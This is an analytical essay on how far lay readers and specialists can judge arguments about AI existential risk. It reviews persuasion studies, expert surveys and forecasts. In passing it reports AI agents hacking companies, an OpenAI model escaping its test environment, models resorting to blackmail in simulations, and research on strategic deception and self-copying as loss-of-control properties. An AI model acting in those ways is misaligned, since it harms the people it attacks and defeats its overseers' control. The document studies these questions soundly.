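# How far to trust non-experts' judgements of AI safety arguments

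## What does judging an AI safety argument require?

An AI safety argument is a chain of reasons for or against the claim that AI systems will cause serious harm, or that some measure would prevent it. Researchers make such arguments to one another, but much of their audience is lay readers, meaning people who lack the technical knowledge to check an argument's specialist premises, however educated they are otherwise. Most voters, legislators and judges are lay readers. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to bar five companies, including OpenAI and Google, from building or releasing new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. A judge can look into the cyberattacks much as in any other case, but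 can't assess the claim about destroying humanity in the same way.

Most people meet that claim in print, often as two confident accounts that cannot both be right. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a forecast co-written by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In its "race" ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. He turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate for money, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and later returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Both men write well and sound sure of their views. The Irish Times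 columnist Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

### The terms

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in an argument that AI is dangerous does not show that AI is safe. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves people's beliefs, whether or not it is sound. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as Alexander's "one in five".

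Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers and users may want different things. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system aligned with its developer may refuse a user's instructions.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, though some writers use the term more narrowly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses it mainly for extinction, because extinction dominates the public debate. Definitions of "control" also vary. For Uuk and colleagues, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to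 set goals and reliably achieve them, which people could lose through disruption alone, without any machine taking charge. Two writers can therefore agree that "loss of control" is likely while expecting different futures.

### An argument for alarm

Stripped down, the usual argument for alarm runs:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Nobody can reliably make those systems pursue the goals people intend.
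3. So people may lose control of them.

A lay reader can check part of the opening premise in a newspaper. Swenson reports that AI agents hacked government websites and companies in 2026, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company on its own in July. Claims about how capable such systems will become, and how soon, are forecasts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that the belief in imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A reader can accept the first view without accepting the second.

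Judging the premise about goals requires specialists, who can test it by experiment. In one study, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another system, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. These are toy cases. For larger systems, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies covering eight properties that could help an AI escape control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them rated each study on whether the test measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

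The specialists rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, more than a year behind the frontier when the paper appeared. Even the specialists' verdict depended on how strictly they marked. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", but strict marking would make that "highly implausible" and generous marking could make it "weakly plausible".

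Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a system with slightly wrong goals will not necessarily take over. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) works from a fuller version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which states the missing steps: some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, the problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad objects to how people defend these steps. They show that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, then conclude that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. But Thorstad does not rob banks, for example, even though money would help achieve many of Thorstad's goals, because other things matter too.

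The argument uses "misaligned" in two senses, one mild and one drastic. In Thorstad's example, an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but no one needs to fear it. Experiments with keys and tomatoes support the claim that systems will be misaligned in this mild sense, but the conclusion depends on their being drastically misaligned. Noticing that the meaning has changed between premise and conclusion takes patience but no knowledge of computer science.

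Thorstad doubts that anyone can fill the gap, partly because GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving tumours to every living human. That refusal is evidence about what a model writes when asked, but rather weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting by itself. Thorstad's objection leaves the alarming conclusion unproved but does not show that it is false.

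### An argument for reassurance

The argument from checkpoints holds that disaster would need human cooperation at many points, and that people can withhold it. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind remarks of this kind, in substance as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. These include building it, giving up control over the resources it needs, creating a fully automated economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
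2. At any checkpoint, people have the opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by deciding well.

Anyone can confirm by logic that an AI that is never built will not harm anyone, but the later checkpoints are less certain. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons rather than wait for access, earn money on financial markets, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. These powers come from the definition of a superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain, and nobody has tested one. The objection therefore cannot show that the checkpoints would fail, only that they are not guaranteed to work.

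The checkpoint before construction is the most promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop. The argument leaves out both conditions. Specialists can study whether people would recognise the danger, and the evidence so far is mixed at best. New abilities have appeared in large models without warning, and tools for explaining a model's inner workings sometimes give plausible but misleading explanations.

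There is a public record of whether the laboratories cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, a co-author of both this paper and the evidence review, works at that institute.) Swoboda and colleagues infer that the laboratories will not act responsibly when more is at stake. That inference is less secure now than in 2025, since Swenson reports that some chief executives have voiced support for slowing down, though voicing support falls well short of halting.

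This argument also has a logical gap, similar to the one in the argument for alarm. "People can prevent it" does not imply "people will prevent it". Read strictly, the two arguments' conclusions are compatible. For example, a town may flood even though its residents can build a wall. The disagreement starts when one side takes "may" to mean "probably will" and the other takes "can" to mean "surely would".

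### Who can check what

Sorting the pieces of both arguments by who could check them gives roughly this:

| Claim | Who can check it | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are building AI systems that act on their own | Anyone | News reports, company statements |
| An AI that nobody builds does no harm | Anyone | Logic |
| "Power would be useful" does not imply "AI will seize it"; "can prevent" does not imply "will prevent" | Anyone | Logic |
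| Training sometimes produces goals that developers did not intend | Specialists | Experiments |
| Developers can recognise a dangerous system in time | Specialists, in part | Tests of existing models |
| Future systems will want power badly enough to disempower humanity | Nobody yet | |
| A superintelligence could get round every human safeguard | Nobody yet | |
| Companies and governments will cooperate to stop in time | Nobody yet | |

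Lay readers can judge more than they might expect, but most of the dispute is over the claims at the bottom of the table. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Claims about causes made up 28.6% of the premises and 40.1% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 10.7% and 25.7%. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures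 to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure.

One podcast is a narrow sample, and language models did the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they inspected. In 76% of cases, the supporting argument had at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated current facts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Current facts are also the easiest to look up, so someone reading alone could check every stated fact and still never examine the premise that decides whether the argument holds.

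### No answer key

People get better at judging when they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who judges an argument about existential risk may wait decades, and if the pessimists are right, nobody may be alive to find out. A good outcome would not settle much either. If Alexander's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in four, that leaves a three in four chance of survival, so survival would be consistent with both Alexander's view and Pinker's.

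Specialists are in the same position. Uuk and colleagues explain that they cannot validate their scoring rules because there is no independent standard for the true plausibility of loss of control. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions. Technical training therefore lets a person check more premises but does not supply the missing answers. Specialists' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

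Readers get some feedback from a dated forecast, such as "AI 2027", because they can compare its claims with events. This tests the early steps of the scenario, but the last step, from very capable AI to catastrophe, can remain open even if every earlier step happens on the predicted date.

### What being convinced is worth

A reader finishes an essay and finds it convincing. How much should that raise the reader's credence that the argument is sound? It depends on how often the same reader finds unsound arguments convincing. The measure is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the reader's own conviction:

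P(convinced given sound) / P(convinced given unsound)

Under Bayes' theorem, a reader updates by multiplying the prior odds that the argument is sound by this ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a credence of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that sound arguments convince this reader 70% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. The ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17, so being convinced raises the reader's credence to about 23%.

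If 20 of 100 arguments are sound, and the reader is convinced by 14 of those and by 48 of the 80 unsound ones, then 14 of the 62 arguments that convince the reader are sound, or 23%. The reader's feeling of having seen the point raises the probability that an argument is sound by three percentage points, from 20% to 23%.

Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are sound, and a reader is convinced by 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The reader is then convinced by 16 of the 20 sound arguments and 16 of the 80 unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so learning that an argument convinced this reader should raise the credence that it is sound from 20% to 50%.

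These readers differ in discrimination, the ability to be convinced more often by sound arguments than by unsound ones. A reader can be hard to convince without discriminating well. A stubborn reader who accepts 7% of sound arguments and 6% of unsound ones has the same ratio as the easy-going reader who accepts 70% and 60%, so either reader, once convinced, should raise their confidence that the argument is sound from 20% to only 23%. Failing to be convinced is also evidence, and it is stronger when the reader discriminates better. When an argument doesn't convince them, the 70/60 reader should drop from 20% to about 16%, and the 80/20 reader to about 6%.

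All these figures concern whether the argument is sound. The conclusion might be true even if the argument is unsound, so credence in the conclusion also depends on how likely that is. Suppose a reader would give the conclusion a 10% chance if the argument were unsound and 100% if it were sound. Raising the probability of soundness from 20% to 23% then raises credence in the conclusion from 28% to about 30%, while raising it from 20% to 50% raises credence to 55%.

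Nobody knows their own two rates for AI safety arguments. Measuring them would require arguments already marked sound or unsound, and no such marking exists for the disputed ones. A reader can still learn something from pairs of opposing arguments. Koçak and colleagues judged that 82% of their optimist–pessimist pairs on existential risk had conclusions that one person could not hold at the same time. If two arguments each claim to establish their conclusion, and the conclusions can't both be true, at least one argument is unsound. A reader who has been convinced by both has therefore accepted an unsound argument, and can know this without knowing which one it was.

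## What happens when the public reads arguments about AI risk?

Researchers have mostly measured how far people's answers change after they read or hear an argument about AI risk, and even those results are hard to interpret. They have not really measured how often unsound arguments convince people, which is harder to do and which readers cannot measure for themselves.

### Five hundred readers, one argument each

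In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), the research group AI Impacts described a "small and scrappy" poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest of its four rounds. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

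In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3%. The initial estimates were fairly high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. This looks bad for the public's judgement, but participants may have just been agreeing that AI will contribute a lot to music, which is probably true. Their estimates of the risk slightly support this explanation, since the music argument was the third worst at raising them.

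In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

It makes sense that adding a reply makes an argument less persuasive, but it is odder that people end up less worried than before they read anything. This could be reasonable if they already knew the argument and only the reply was new to them, or if they had expected the case for alarm to be stronger. They may also just go along with whatever they read last. A commenter on the poll suggested testing this by following each counterargument with a response and seeing whether opinion reverses again.

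The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, although campaigners often use it. Another commenter pointed out a likely reason. The text gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction, and more than half of the participants had started above that. Someone who started at 24% would have a good reason to lower their estimate after reading this.

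### How much of this is noise?

How participants entered their estimates of AI risk probably affected the results a lot. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users' estimates changed more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave lower estimates before reading anything, possibly because two of the buttons covered answers below 5%, which made such answers look normal. So some of the slider users whose estimates changed may not have changed their minds.

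A rough calculation helps here. In a round of 500, 20% is 100 people going up and 15% is 75 going down. If each of those 175 people had moved up or down at random, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all. The 21–7 split in the first round would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the tiny round gives better evidence of an effect than the big one. (AI Impacts did compare separate rounds, though, rather than assigning counterarguments at random within one.)

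The ranking of the arguments is even less reliable. With 500 people split among eleven arguments, about 45 read each one, and perhaps nine of those raised their estimates while seven lowered them. A few different answers could reorder the list. The average ratings were also close together, all between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the music argument's third place should not carry much weight. The same is true of the finding that arguments about human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents.

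Some individual answers are hard to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a clearer result from a survey of people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Because Soares also co-wrote the study, it is not an independent test of how persuasive Soares was.

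Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because respondents chose from seven wide bands. Most (61%) chose the same band both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

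Kestin and Soares broke the results down by how much people said they had known beforehand:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

A sound argument and an unsound one could both produce this pattern, so the table doesn't show that the talk fooled beginners while experts saw through it. The "20% of experts" were two self-described experts. The other differences may arise because people who already knew the argument had already adjusted their estimates to it, while for newcomers it was new evidence. Since the groups started with similar estimates, this explanation requires that people who knew the argument had also adjusted to other things, such as the replies to it. A similar pattern appears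 outside AI. In randomised experiments on science funding and satellite cyberattacks, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generally found the largest shifts among people who knew least about the subject.

Newcomers also gained the most confidence. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.30 across the whole group and by 0.80 among those who had known a little beforehand. People whose estimates rose tended to become more confident too, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. That may well be right, but a persuasive talk with a hidden mistake would also make people more confident, and newcomers are the least likely to spot the mistake.

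Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. That split is 3,734 times more likely if people who change their answer raise it 83% of the time than if they raise it half the time. The ratio is strong evidence that answers rose, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments were sound, because a talk full of fallacies would get the same ratio if 29 of 35 people raised their answers.

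The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not check whether the change lasted. Some people may also have felt they should look persuaded, although the survey was anonymous.

### Experiments with a comparison group

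Randomised experiments deal with some of these problems. The newest one on AI risk, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers from 815 Americans without training in computer science or AI. The main question was whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views (it made little difference), so most participants read neutral explainers about chatbots or recommendation systems. But 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

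The Doomsday readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both measures rose slightly among the readers of neutral texts, so the packet had an effect beyond that of answering a survey twice.

Hou and colleagues call the result inconclusive for loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk, because people judged different statements before and after reading. Beforehand, they judged mild claims, such as that humans may rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they judged strong ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 among Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 among neutral readers. The Doomsday packet may therefore have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, but the change of questions makes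 it hard to tell.

Much shorter texts can also change people's views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a few introductory lines. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. The evidence for an effect was much weaker on a ten-point scale, so the answer format mattered here as well.

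A headline contains hardly any argument. If five headlines can move people by a quarter of a point, some of a full essay's effect may also come from its alarming conclusion rather than its reasoning. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to give one group the whole argument and another group only its conclusion.

The largest effects appear when people are asked whether a text changed their minds. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked how it had affected them. 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson had no control group and did not ask about their concern beforehand, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family. In the AI Impacts poll, which measured people twice, only 20% raised their estimates. The two studies used different texts, and concern is different from probability, but I would not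 put much weight on people's own reports that a text has changed their minds.

### Believing a warning and acting on it

Campaigners want to know what will make people act, which is a separate question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to get them to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

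This method can only rank messages against one another, so something has to come last even if every message works. People may also accept a warning that doesn't make them want to sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI risk.

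Trippenbach and Scala, who ran the test, work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They take existential risk seriously, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that could also prevent a catastrophe. If the strategy works, many people will support those rules without having judged the argument about catastrophe, so their support won't be evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

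Polls from 2026 show that people can believe AI threatens humanity without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than that of any other issue over the previous year. By September, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

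Perhaps these people think that nothing can be done, or that extinction is a long way off. Or perhaps they don't mean their answers the way a forecaster would. One commenter on the AI Impacts poll argued that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction. If that is right, a shift from 11% to 13% in a survey may not reflect any change in what respondents believe.

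Concrete events seem to persuade some people who are not persuaded by authorities. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compared two scripts in focus groups held in July and August 2026, where participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and after hearing about it they no longer found catastrophic risks implausible.

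Engagious gives no sample size, did not assign people at random and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not account for the whole effect. The story is real evidence, because it shows that a system can get out of its developers' control, but it does not show that such an escape could disempower humanity, which is the step Thorstad finds missing from the argument for alarm. Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script that promised benefits for health, food and the economy, and many participants did not believe it. This is one of the few tests of a reassuring message, but the script did not argue that AI is safe.

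### Why people reject the warning

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at the sceptics' reasons. The statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans for their views that year and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Some comments fell under several headings:

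| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough, for example because it isn't sentient | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other problems come first, which is not really a rejection of the danger. One respondent wrote that "It's not nuclear war bad", but something can be less bad than nuclear war and still be quite bad. The statement compared AI to nuclear war, so people who disliked the comparison had to disagree with the whole statement. Younger respondents were especially likely to put other problems first (43.3%, against 27.8% of older ones), and many people mentioned climate change.

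The reply "not yet" often leaves out an assumption. AI's inability to cause extinction today is a good reason not to worry today only if the danger will arrive slowly or people will have time to respond when it does. Those assumptions might be true, and they are close to what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. Some respondents did say that the danger was decades away or more, but Rethink Priorities noticed that many treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry. The reply can also go out of date. One person pointed out that Siri could not reliably take down a text message, which was true in 2023.

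Some respondents who trusted in human control argued that AI does only what people program it to do. The experiment in which an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests counts against that. Another respondent reasonably asked why someone couldn't just switch off the computer, which is a short version of the checkpoint argument.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing with the statement, and may have made up a justification after deciding that they disagreed. If so, answering their objection might not change their minds. Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed, many of whom simply repeated that AI was risky. We therefore know far less about people's weak reasons for accepting the warning than about their weak reasons for dismissing it.

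### Movement and accuracy

None of this shows whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone at the Harvard talk who moved from 50% to 70% would improve their score from 0.25 to 0.09 if the catastrophe happens, but worsen it from 0.25 to 0.49 if it doesn't.

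On average, moving from 50% to 70% improves the score only if the true probability is above 60%, halfway between the two estimates. Likewise, dropping from 26% to zero improves it only if the true probability is below 13%. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't tell which of these people improved. We also can't tell whether extra confidence helped, since it helps only those who are right. Willingness to sign a petition can't be scored for accuracy at all, because it isn't an estimate.

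Measuring whether readers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones would take a different kind of experiment, one that compares their responses to both. The music decoy comes closest so far, but it was a single argument with about 45 readers. Researchers could do better without first settling whether AI is dangerous. They could take a valid argument, for alarm or for reassurance, and make a second version with a logical flaw, such as treating "can prevent" as if it meant "will prevent". If readers found both versions equally convincing, that would be direct evidence that they had missed the flaw. Researchers who study debate have instead used questions whose answers they already know.

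## Do people with technical knowledge judge these arguments better?

Calling lay readers poor judges of AI safety arguments implies that someone else judges them better. In medicine that comparison is easy to make, because a biopsy can confirm that a radiologist has spotted a tumour other people would miss. There is no comparable test for the disputed claims about AI, so researchers instead ask what specialists believe, check whether specialists agree with one another, or score people's forecasts of smaller events that have since happened. None of these methods directly measures whether someone can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

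### Three kinds of knowledge

Building AI systems teaches people how training works, where it goes wrong and what current models can do. An engineer is well placed to judge whether we can learn anything about larger models from the experiment with keys and chests.

Reading the literature on AI safety helps in a different way, by teaching people how others have replied to an argument. A newcomer who thinks an off switch would make AI safe may not know the reply that a system pursuing a goal may have a reason to stop people using the switch, or the objections to that reply.

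Forecasting is a separate skill from technical knowledge. Good forecasters know how often trends continue and how often dramatic predictions fail, and they have learned how confident to be from the mistakes in their own scored forecasts.

The argument for alarm draws on three kinds of expertise. Engineers are best placed to judge whether developers can control a system's goals, people who know the literature to judge whether anyone has defended the step from "power would be useful" to "AI will seize it", and forecasters to judge how soon any of this might happen. The "AI expert" in a newspaper article may have only one of these kinds of expertise.

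### People who build AI

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about extinction. The 1,321 who answered one version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares, who adapted that question for the Harvard audience. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The survey is now three years old but is still used for comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 language models' answers with it, though models trained on human writing are hardly an independent check.

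The Americans in AI Impacts' own poll started from a median estimate of 11%, six percentage points above the researchers' median of 5%. That gap doesn't show that the public overestimates the risk, because the researchers' median may not be right. Researchers disagree so widely that 11% is well within their range, and many of them may never have studied the arguments.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well they know them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew a list of concepts, some from AI safety and some from ordinary machine learning:

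| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser) | 77% |
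| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad criticises, is central to the argument for alarm. Not knowing the term, as 63% of respondents did not, looks like a serious gap, but some of them clearly had the idea. Although only 37% knew even a little about the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Similarly, 43% did not know "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, but many of them probably do this routinely.

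People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief.

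Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some people, but those who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample were both well-read and very worried, so they alone might account for much of the correlation between knowing the research and worrying about AI.

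If ignorance were the main cause, reading about the arguments should change people's minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's warning about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of the self-described experts at Harvard did not change their answers either. A five-minute excerpt also covers very little of the literature.

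In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### What experts like to read

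In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers a set of introductory materials on AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, and their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They liked a piece by Joe Carlsmith least, although his is the version of the argument for alarm that Thorstad found complete enough to criticise step by step. In their comments, the researchers asked for more evidence and less philosophy, and some disliked the focus on extinction.

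This result may not show that technical people are better at spotting weak arguments. Readers of the study objected that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The posts' main point is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, which few machine-learning researchers would dispute. The researchers may therefore have preferred the text that said least about the disputed claim, much as the public rated AI Impacts' argument about music highly. Carlsmith commits to a whole chain of claims, so a critical reader has more to reject.

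Another reader suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the preference came from respect for well-known colleagues, but Gates and Burns did not test this. The study had only 28 participants, and the ranking is better evidence of how to write for engineers than of which argument is sound.

### People who work on AI safety

Safety researchers know the literature, but their judgement is an imperfect standard because they often disagree about what is good work in their own field. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then scored it again. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences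 of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed on 49% of all judgements but on 68% of those made with strong confidence, so discussion alone does not explain the increase. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 strong-confidence pairs in which the researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%. It was higher because the proposals differed more clearly, not because the researchers had become better judges.

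How accurate could judges be if they agree this often? Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

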